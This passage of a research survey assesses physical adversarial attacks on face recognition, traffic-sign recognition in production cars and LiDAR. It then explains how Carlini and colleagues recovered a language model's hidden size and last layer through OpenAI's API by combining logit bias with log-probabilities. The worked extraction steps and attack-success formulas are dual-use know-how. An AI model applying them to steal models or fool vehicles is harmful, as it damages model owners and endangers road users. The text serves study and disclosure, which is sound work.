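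Faces give the attacker steadier conditions. In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. They computed each pattern over a set of photos of the wearer's face, and introduced the printability score that later work adopted. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the glasses avoided recognition more than 80% of the time, while success at impersonation depended on who was being impersonated.

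Eykholt and colleagues point out that distance, pose and lighting varied little in these tests. This is a serious limitation for a street camera, but it matters much less for a door lock or a passport gate, where the person stands still at a set distance. A bigger obstacle there is access to the model, since Sharif and colleagues worked mainly with models whose parameters they had. In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), they reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

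### How much success falls outside

How much success an attack loses depends mostly on whether the attacker planned for the conditions. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used software to apply random changes of view and brightness to altered traffic signs. The changes undid 89.75% of the successes of a standard attack, but only 3.6% of the successes of an attack optimised over such changes. The table compares easier and harder tests of attacks whose designers planned for the conditions.

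| Attack | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object given a chosen wrong label | Simulated views: 83.4% | Photographs of two prints: 82% and 59% |
| Traffic sign read as another sign | Random changes in software: 95.5% | Filmed from a car: 95.7% |
| Stickers on a stop sign, American classifier | Fixed positions: 100% | Filmed from a car: 84.8% |
| Stickers on a stop sign, German classifier | Fixed positions: 80% | Filmed from a car: 87.5% |
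| Poster hiding a stop sign from YOLOv2 | Indoors: 85.6% | Outdoors: 72.5% |
| Stickers hiding a stop sign from YOLOv2 | Indoors: 85.0% | Outdoors: 63.5% |

The last two rows, from the Eykholt group's *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), are the best evidence on the effect of moving outdoors, because the model and the type of attack stayed the same. Success fell by 13 points for the poster and 22 for the stickers. Each figure is based on 215 to 247 video frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The German classifier's apparent improvement on the road may be due to chance, because the 80% comes from only 15 photographs.

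An overall success rate can also obscure poor results for one type of attack. Sitawarin and colleagues say in their summary that their success rates exceed 95% in the physical world. This is true of their altered traffic signs and the signs they designed from scratch, but their altered company logos, which the model was meant to classify as traffic signs, worked in only 56.6% of frames. All three figures exclude frames in which the system's first stage did not detect the sign.

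The attackers in the table had the target's parameters, and the targets were research models from 2018 or earlier. The drop in success rate from indoors to outdoors may be a reasonable first guess for other systems. The success rates themselves are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a current detector or a commercial face-recognition product, which an outsider would have to attack by transfer, using a patch developed on a different model.

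Claims from outside the laboratory are harder to check. In 2024 an official at US Central Command said that the tyres Russia had laid on its bombers were meant to confuse image matching. This doesn't establish that a weapon ever missed because of them. Tyres are closer to the noise patch that Thys and colleagues used as a control than to a computed pattern, though enough of them could hide the outline of a wing. Measuring the effect would require running pictures of the same aircraft, with and without tyres, through the weapon's own matching software.

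Even with a reliable rate per frame, what a car would do depends on how it combines frames. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign in 63.5% of frames, as in the outdoor test. A car that takes a majority vote over many frames will probably miss the sign, so the argument Lu and colleagues made in July 2017 would count in the attack's favor. A car that accepts a single detection in ten frames would find the sign about 99% of the time if the frames were independent, since 1 − 0.635^10 ≈ 0.99.

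## Adversarial signs and patches against production vehicles

Manufacturers don't publish how their cars combine detections from different frames, so outsiders have to find out by driving past altered signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four production cars this way in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). All four have traffic sign recognition, which reads road signs with a camera and displays them to the driver.

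### Three published attacks on four cars

The researchers borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years. They name five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and tested four of them. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four models they tested or which result belongs to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4.

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2, the Eykholt group's method for computing stickers; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019); and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt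 the attacks with the teams' advice. In the original test conditions, two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB reached 84.5%, compared with the published 60.5%.

The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. C2 recognises both, C1 only stop signs, and C3 and C4 only speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations with three attacks and two surrogates. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

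| Car | Signs it recognises | Keeps a hidden sign in memory | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The two were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, which both hid the stop sign from C2 but did not hide the speed limit sign. Three runs are too few to tell whether these attacks would always hide the stop sign or only usually do so, but their consistency is striking because they were built without any knowledge of the car.

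The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on research models. Such papers usually measure success per frame, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it over each whole approach to a sign. The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore reflects differences in both the systems attacked and the way success was measured.

The published transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its paper reported success against an unnamed production vehicle, yet it hid nothing from any of the four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. The teams behind earlier tests on commercial vehicles told Wang and colleagues that they had each tried their attack only once, on one vehicle model.

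### Cars that keep signs in memory

Object-tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. To see whether the production cars did the same, Wang and colleagues parked each car and held up an ordinary sign ahead of it for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. C1 never kept the sign in memory, but C2, C3 and C4 kept it every time, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it only after passing that place.

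The researchers call this design spatial memorization. It makes sense for speed limits, which begin to apply at the sign. The cars display a new limit only once they reach the sign, so the software has to store it until then.

A car with such a memory is harder to attack by hiding a sign and easier to attack by making one appear. To hide a stop sign, a patch must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, since a single detection stores it until the car has passed. To make a false sign appear, a patch has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A hiding patch that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

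0.9^10 ≈ 35%,

while an appearing patch that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas that researchers can apply to measurements on ordinary models. They divide the distance d over which the model can detect the sign into n stretches and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. If the car drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, it has d/vt chances to do so, spread over the n stretches. The estimated success of a hiding attack on the whole system is then

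SysHA = f₁^(d/nvt) · f₂^(d/nvt) · … · fₙ^(d/nvt),

and that of an appearing attack is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(d/nvt) · (1 − f₂)^(d/nvt) · … · (1 − fₙ)^(d/nvt).

If an attack works in half the frames at every distance, then with five chances SysHA is about 3% and SysAA is about 97%. The usual measure, which averages over frames, would be 50% for both.

The researchers reprinted the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They calculated each attack's success rate against the model it was designed for and its average success rate against six other models.

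| Attack | Own model, per frame | Own model, SysHA | Six other models, per frame | Six other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

If the formula is right, even an attacker who has the model's parameters would rarely hide a sign with RP2 or FTE from a car that stores the signs it detects. SIB keeps about half its success because it worked in most frames at every distance. RP2 fails mainly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

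The formula's result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parking test shows only that one second is enough. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

Measured this way, SIB's appearing attack looks stronger than its hiding attack, although it works in fewer frames. Its SysAA is 87.6% on its own model and 64.2% on the six others. Some refinements of appearing attacks add very little to SysAA. One design raised the per-frame rate from under 70% to over 80%, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. The same asymmetry applies to defences, because a defence against false signs has to work at every moment, while a defence against hiding only has to expose the sign for a moment.

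### Why most of the attacks failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars, but their results for individual cars fit this explanation poorly. Both successes were on C2, which memorizes signs. C1, the only car that doesn't, resisted all six combinations.

The researchers' scoring weakens this objection slightly. They judged a stop-sign attack by whether the car displayed the sign before passing it. If C1 showed the sign even briefly, the attack presumably counted as a failure, much as it would for a car with a memory. But then the C1 result shows only that a strict scoring rule makes hiding a sign difficult, and is not evidence that memory is the cause.

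The pattern of successes is also hard to explain by chance detections. All six successes on the cars came from two combinations. SysHA averaged 12.6% on the six research models, which Wang and colleagues consider similar to the result on the cars. If each of the 90 runs had independently had that chance of success, about 11 would have succeeded, scattered over many combinations. Whether a particular patch works on a particular car's model therefore seems to matter much more than moment-to-moment luck. The results on the research models also suggest this, since RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on unfamiliar models than on their own, presumably because one or two of the six models missed the altered sign at nearly every distance.

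A simpler explanation for most of the failures is that the patches never fooled those cars' models. The cars display no frame-by-frame output, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a patch had failed throughout or only for a single second. A better test could use the cars' memory. If researchers showed C2, C3 or C4 an altered speed limit for one second at each of several distances, the later display would show at which distances the model had detected it.

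The low speed probably also made the attack harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. A patch that hides the sign with 90% probability in each second would hide it for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph, again assuming independence. If memory matters as much as Wang and colleagues suspect, the 6.67% success rate is probably lower than it would be on ordinary roads.

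Maps can't explain the failures, because no map would include a sign that somebody had just put up on a parking roof. On a public road, a map could help the car by listing a stop sign that the camera missed. The researchers found that 12 of the 13 leading brands in the United States with sign recognition mention only a camera on their websites and in their manuals.

Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why C2 was so vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may use an older model, because car makers are slow to adopt new designs, or that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms. A detector that needs more evidence before it accepts a stop sign will make fewer false detections, but a sticker can also hide a real sign from it more easily.

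### How many cars the result covers

Wang and colleagues say their results can generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divided the total sales of the five brands on their list, about 4.4 million cars, by 13.3 million, their upper limit for the number of cars sold with sign recognition.

The calculation counts five brands, but the researchers tested four cars. The other four brands make up 19% of the total if the untested car was the Toyota, and 30% if it was the Mazda. The calculation also treats one model as representative of everything its brand sold. A result for a Toyota Camry would have to hold for every Toyota pickup and hybrid, whatever its camera and software, and even if it has no sign recognition. The words "at least" aren't justified, because the same overcounting inflates the brands' sales as well as the total.

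The study's main finding also undermines the extrapolation. An attack that always worked on one car failed on three others and didn't carry over from one sign to another on the same car, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a different model from the same brand. The four cars do show that sign-recognition products differ a great deal. The 33.2% is better read as the combined size of the brands involved.

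Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers, including the maker of C2, of the results but report no fix. Because of the anonymity agreement, someone who owns one of the five named models can't tell from the study whether it is the vulnerable one.

### False signs, lanes and projections

Before this study, the evidence from real cars came mostly from demonstrations on one vehicle. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, tried to make a production car misread one speed limit as another. They had no access to the car's sign-recognition model. They altered the signs only in shades of grey so that people might take the changes for wear or sun damage.

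The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer, so they screened them before printing. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, filmed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the images through a different classifier from the one used to compute the attack. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size, and drove past them on a desert test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

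About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, on almost every lap. Even if the researchers had printed all 100 selected signs, that rate would yield about 40 working signs, under 3% of the 1,500 candidates. The selection is fair because an attacker can do the same with a television and a camera. But to find out which printed signs work, the attacker also needs the right car to drive past them.

The 40% isn't comparable with the 6.67% from the later study. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, but that is the aim of a hiding attack. They also counted a sign that froze the recognition system for about a minute as a success. Spatial memorization could help or hinder this type of attack. The patch has to work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, and close up if later readings replace earlier ones.

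Morgulis and colleagues also describe attacks on a Tesla that Tencent's Keen Security Lab published in 2019. The lab's researchers had reverse-engineered the car, so they knew far more about it than a roadside attacker would. They switched on the automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. They also found that the car might miss a heavily blurred lane marking and that stickers on the road could produce a false lane, though they did not show the false lane in real driving conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites later research in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane before a driver could have reacted.

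An attacker can also use light instead of paper. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a projector showed false traffic signs to a vehicle's cameras and the vehicle interpreted them as real. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied such projections in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) and called the attacks "split-second" phantoms. A projection leaves nothing behind for a maintenance crew to find. It might also only need to be brief if the car stores the signs it detects, although the parking test didn't include exposures shorter than a second.

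### Signs from an image generator

Spatial memorization should make appearing attacks work well on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reported results that fit this prediction. The attack, DiffSign, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw a picture that a car's software detects as a traffic sign but a person doesn't see as one. During generation, one score measures how confidently YOLO v5 detects the chosen sign, and another keeps the picture close to a text description, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

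Ma and colleagues tested 60 cm posters on two production cars from leading brands. They showed one car a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign, with the posters either straight ahead or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each arrangement while an observer in the back seat checked the display. After each pass, they moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear, so that one success couldn't count twice. The false sign appeared in 97% of passes.

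This is strong evidence that the attack works on those two cars, but weaker evidence about what the computation contributed, because the researchers describe no control on the cars, such as an ordinary poster of the same shape and colours. Their other experiments suggest that colour and shape matter more to sign detectors, and text more to people. A production car may accept a fairly wide range of round, red-bordered pictures as speed limits. The result would be the same for the driver, but a manufacturer would need to know whether the car misreads such pictures in general or only the computed ones.

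The posters are less discreet than the idea suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life. Earlier attacks did worse, except those that kept the word "STOP" in the picture.

Filtering out such pictures is also difficult. On YOLO v5, a defence called NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With another defence, NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

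Ma and colleagues withhold the car brands because of their disclosure to the manufacturers, and report no reply from them. They did not test the false stop sign on a production car. In outdoor tests against a research model, the sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Based on a calculation rather than a test, they argue that a car with spatial memorization would still display the sign every time at night.

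### From the display to the brakes

The tests on production cars measured what the car displayed, and in most of these products the driver still decides whether to stop. Researchers have mostly used simulation to find out what would happen in a car that brakes by itself. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs on a real road from 45 down to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car and deleted some of its stop-sign detections to match those rates. The car's software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

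The simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the best attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%. The tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 detected the sign in 90.4% of frames even with the SIB stickers on it.

The 71.2% is for RP2 on YOLO v2, which couldn't detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points. The later study's 56.8% for RP2 comes from the same measurements, and the unaltered sign would score about 50% there. Counting these misses as attack successes has little effect on SysHA, because a stretch in which nothing is detected multiplies the result by one.

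Wang, Luo and colleagues then corrected the weakness they had found in these attacks. Earlier designers had trained their patches on signs of all sizes, including sizes at which detection no longer mattered. Training that concentrated on the sizes at which a sign appears near the critical distances increased the rate of violations by about 70%, again in simulation. That the published attacks failed is therefore poor evidence that a well-designed one would, at least if the attacker knows the detector and the car's braking distance.

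An appearing attack can also have a high SysAA without affecting the car's braking. A single detection may be enough to put a false stop sign on the display, but the car must detect the sign early enough to stop. In simulation, Ma and colleagues' poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while posters from three earlier versions of the attack never did. The car recognised one of these, the SIB poster, only from about 15 metres away, which was too late to affect its decision.

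Some newer driving software uses a single model to turn camera images into driving commands, with no separate sign detector. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents patches designed to steer such a vehicle along a route the attacker chooses. In simulation, the attack also worked on two models it was not built on, completing the hijack in 79% to 100% of attempts depending on the route. The researchers also showed the patches to a physical test vehicle on a phone screen, and its steering followed the active patch in both environments they tried. The vehicle was a research platform, so how well the attack would work against a production car is still unknown.

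### Lasers against LiDAR

Many self-driving vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times the reflections. Light travels about 30 cm per nanosecond, so a reflection that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse has made a round trip of 30 metres, and the sensor records an object 15 metres away. An attacker who knows when the sensor fires can time a pulse to arrive 100 nanoseconds later, which creates a false point at 15 metres. With thousands of such points, the attacker can imitate the shape of a car.

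Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, known as a fingerprint. *Navigating Threats*, a 2024 survey, explains that these features make it hard to inject a chosen shape. They help less against an attacker who only wants to remove objects, who can fire unsynchronised pulses much faster than the sensor does. Nearly every measurement then picks up false returns, and the real reflections get lost among them.

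Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine commercial LiDARs and found weaknesses in older and newer models alike, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no existing countermeasure reliably prevents serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. Once jamming has turned the sensor's points into near-random noise, software that receives only those points cannot rebuild the scene, so its method uses the full light signal that the sensor records before it computes any points.

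Aiming a laser is harder than placing a patch, because the laser has to stay on a small sensor on a moving vehicle. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that tracks the sensor and aims automatically, along with a removal attack intended to work against fingerprinted pulses. They tested removal on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The test didn't demonstrate a collision in traffic. They kept the speed low for safety, so the test also doesn't show that the attack fails at higher speeds.

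An attacker can also target the vehicle's estimate of its position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places along a route where a few false points would most disrupt the matching of LiDAR data to a map. In experiments with ground vehicles, they caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three localisation algorithms they tested.

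A robotaxi's response to such an attack would depend on its other sensors. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks to their effects on the vehicle, lists the conditions under which removing an object from the LiDAR data leads to a collision. The software has to trust the LiDAR over the other sensors, and the attack has to continue with few interruptions while the vehicle is close to the object. A robotaxi operator can check the first condition in its own software, but an outsider would have to test it on the vehicle. These LiDAR experiments used research vehicles or standalone sensors, not robotaxis carrying passengers.

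## Recovering a model's parameters through its API

In one form of model extraction, attackers calculate a model's parameters from the outputs of its API, the interface through which customers' programs query the model. They can then compute adversarial examples on their own copy, where nobody monitors the queries, or stop paying for the service.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish a copied model's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy does the task as well as the original on the inputs that interest the attacker. Fidelity is stricter and requires nearly the same output as the original on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Someone who wants a spam filter of their own needs only accuracy. A spammer who wants to know which messages will get past somebody else's filter needs fidelity, because a copy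 that corrected the filter's mistakes would not reveal them. Training a model on the target's outputs can produce an accurate copy, but to match the target everywhere, an attacker generally has to recover its parameters, or others that compute the same function.

### Solving for a small model

For simple models, the attacker only has to solve some equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

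f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

Here x is a list of d input values, w holds one weight for each, and β is a constant. The commercial services they examined returned f(x) as a confidence value. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w·x + β,

so every answer is a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a lender's model has two inputs. The attacker sends three queries.

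| Query | Confidence returned | ln[f / (1 − f)] | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

So β = 0.5, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now calculate the confidence the lender's model would give any input, such as 0.818 for (1, 1), without paying for another query.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Amazon's machine-learning service. A model that recognised handwritten digits had 64 inputs and ten classes, and therefore 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, which they recovered with 650 queries for 7 cents. A model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, because Amazon sorted numerical inputs into bins before the model saw them. The researchers found the edges of the bins by varying one input until the confidence changed, so the binning added a few cents to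 the cost but gave no real protection.

BigML, a smaller service, let customers charge others to use their decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a size is above 40, until it reaches an endpoint with a label and a confidence value. The confidence values differ enough between endpoints to show which one an input has reached. Since a tree has no equation to solve, the attacker changes one input value at a time and repeatedly halves the range in which the answer changes until they find the threshold. This took 1,150 queries for a tree that assessed credit risk and 4,013 for one built from a survey about steak. On both services, the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

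The researchers had trained all these models themselves, in their own accounts and on public data. The experiments therefore show that the APIs returned enough information to copy a model, but not that anyone had copied a stranger's. Returning only the label is the obvious defence, but it gives limited protection. For some models the attack then needed up to 100 times as many queries. For simple yes-or-no models, however, an average of 827 queries, costing about 8 cents at Amazon's price, produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

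### Why exact copying does not scale

Tramèr and colleagues also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. They needed 11,125 queries, five per parameter, to reach over 99.9% agreement with the original. Later researchers almost exactly recovered networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off. An attacker can nudge the input, measure how fast the output changes, and work out the units' weights from the places where that rate jumps.

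Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why this fails on a production language model. The model accepts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change its input by a tiny amount. Its units are not ReLUs. It contains components that the existing attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. It is orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have extracted. At five queries per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, even if the method worked. Finally, its API rounds the outputs, which may hide the effect of a tiny change.

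### Working backwards from the last layer

Carlini and colleagues got around these obstacles by starting at the other end of the model. To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Just before that, the rest of the model has condensed the prompt p into a hidden vector g(p), a list of h numbers. The last layer turns this into scores by a single matrix multiplication:

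z = W · g(p).

If there are l tokens, W has l rows and h columns. Because l is much larger than h, the scores can't vary freely.

A toy model with three tokens and h = 2 shows what an attacker can learn from this. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third score is always the sum of the first two. The attacker sends three prompts without knowing W or the hidden vectors.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores the attacker sees |
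|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5) |

The scores for C are three times those for A minus those for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because all possible answers lie on one plane in the three-dimensional space of scores. The matrix of answers therefore has rank 2, which equals h.

Real scores contain small rounding errors, so the attacker has to estimate the rank using singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the matrix varies in that direction. The three answers above have singular values of 8.92, 3.22 and 0. In a real model the last values are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. On five of six open models, this gave the hidden size to within one. On the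 sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The answers also reveal most of W. If the attacker writes the scores for A and B side by side, the rows of the resulting matrix are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). This matrix equals W · G, where G is a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying W · G by the hidden vector (3, −1) gives (5, 0, 5), the same result as multiplying the true W by (5, 0). The attacker can't tell from these equations which of the two matrices the model contains, so they recover W only up to an unknown linear transformation G.

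### Getting the scores out of a commercial API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word.

An attacker could combine the two. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the token that would normally come first. If yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that came back, then

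zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from each, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. For example, if B = 50 and a token comes back at −0.1 and R at −38.1, the token's score is 38 above R's with B added, and so 12 below R's without it. Repeating this for the remaining tokens, four at a time, gives the whole list.

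Finding h takes slightly more than h prompts and the scores of slightly more than h tokens. For h = 4,096, that is about 4.2 million queries (4,096² / 4). Recovering the whole layer of a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary would take about 102 million queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making the model repeat one token many times, which yields new scores at each repetition.

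With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Recovering the layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total, and the results matched the real layers almost perfectly once the researchers corrected for G. They did not recover the other layers, in order to protect the models. The paper's headline figures of $200 and $2,000 are for the instruct version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the chat version cost four times as much.

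OpenAI checked the results, which makes this unusually good evidence that an attack works on products in use. But OpenAI knew about the test, so this doesn't show whether the company would have noticed a stranger sending millions of such queries.

### How little the last layer contains

In a model with h = 4,096 and 32,000 tokens, such as Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds

4,096 × 32,000 ≈ 131 million

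parameters, about 2% of 7 billion. The unknown matrix G leaves about 17 million numbers undetermined even within that layer. Nobody can run a language model on its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning it. They also see no obvious way to continue to the next layer, because the steps before the last one are not linear.

The last layer matters more when a company has built its product by adding a private final layer to a public model. Carlini and colleagues mention work from 2021 that extracted such a layer. The attacker can download the public part and compute the hidden vectors, so there is no unknown G, and in the toy example they could solve for W exactly. They would then have the entire model. The survey by Grosse and colleagues showed that building on someone else's model is common, but many companies presumably change more than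 the last layer.

The hidden size is informative because wider models usually have more parameters. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes nearly the same attack, discovered independently, and gives an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size. The researchers spent less than $1,000 and collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers concluded that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and that corrupted answers had inflated the measurement. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers suggested a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo, or at least for the part active for any one token.

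That conclusion depends heavily on the convention about powers of two. A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the raw reading even if no answers were corrupted. OpenAI has not released the right number, so the estimate of 7 billion parameters remains a plausible guess.

### How the companies changed their APIs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper by Carlini and colleagues, gives the timeline. The researchers thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies in December and waited 90 days. Google then changed its API to restrict the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was never vulnerable to this attack.

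A user soon reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, said the API now listed the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. The longer list gives this attack little help, because the attacker needs the scores of the same few thousand tokens for every prompt, and most of those tokens never reach the top 20 without logit bias.

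The change made the attack more expensive without ending it. As long as logit bias affects which token the model picks, an attacker can raise a token's bias until it is chosen. If the top token has a log-probability of −0.5 and another token needs a bias of 6.2 to overtake it, the other token's log-probability is −6.7. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on reconstructing hidden prompts, describes finding the necessary bias by repeatedly halving the range. Narrowing a range of 100 to 0.001 takes 17 queries. Carlini and colleagues found a faster method that needs 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when both settings were available. They estimate that having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper, so extracting the whole layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without both might cost $20,000 instead of $2,000.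 A competitor could afford that but would have little reason to spend it.

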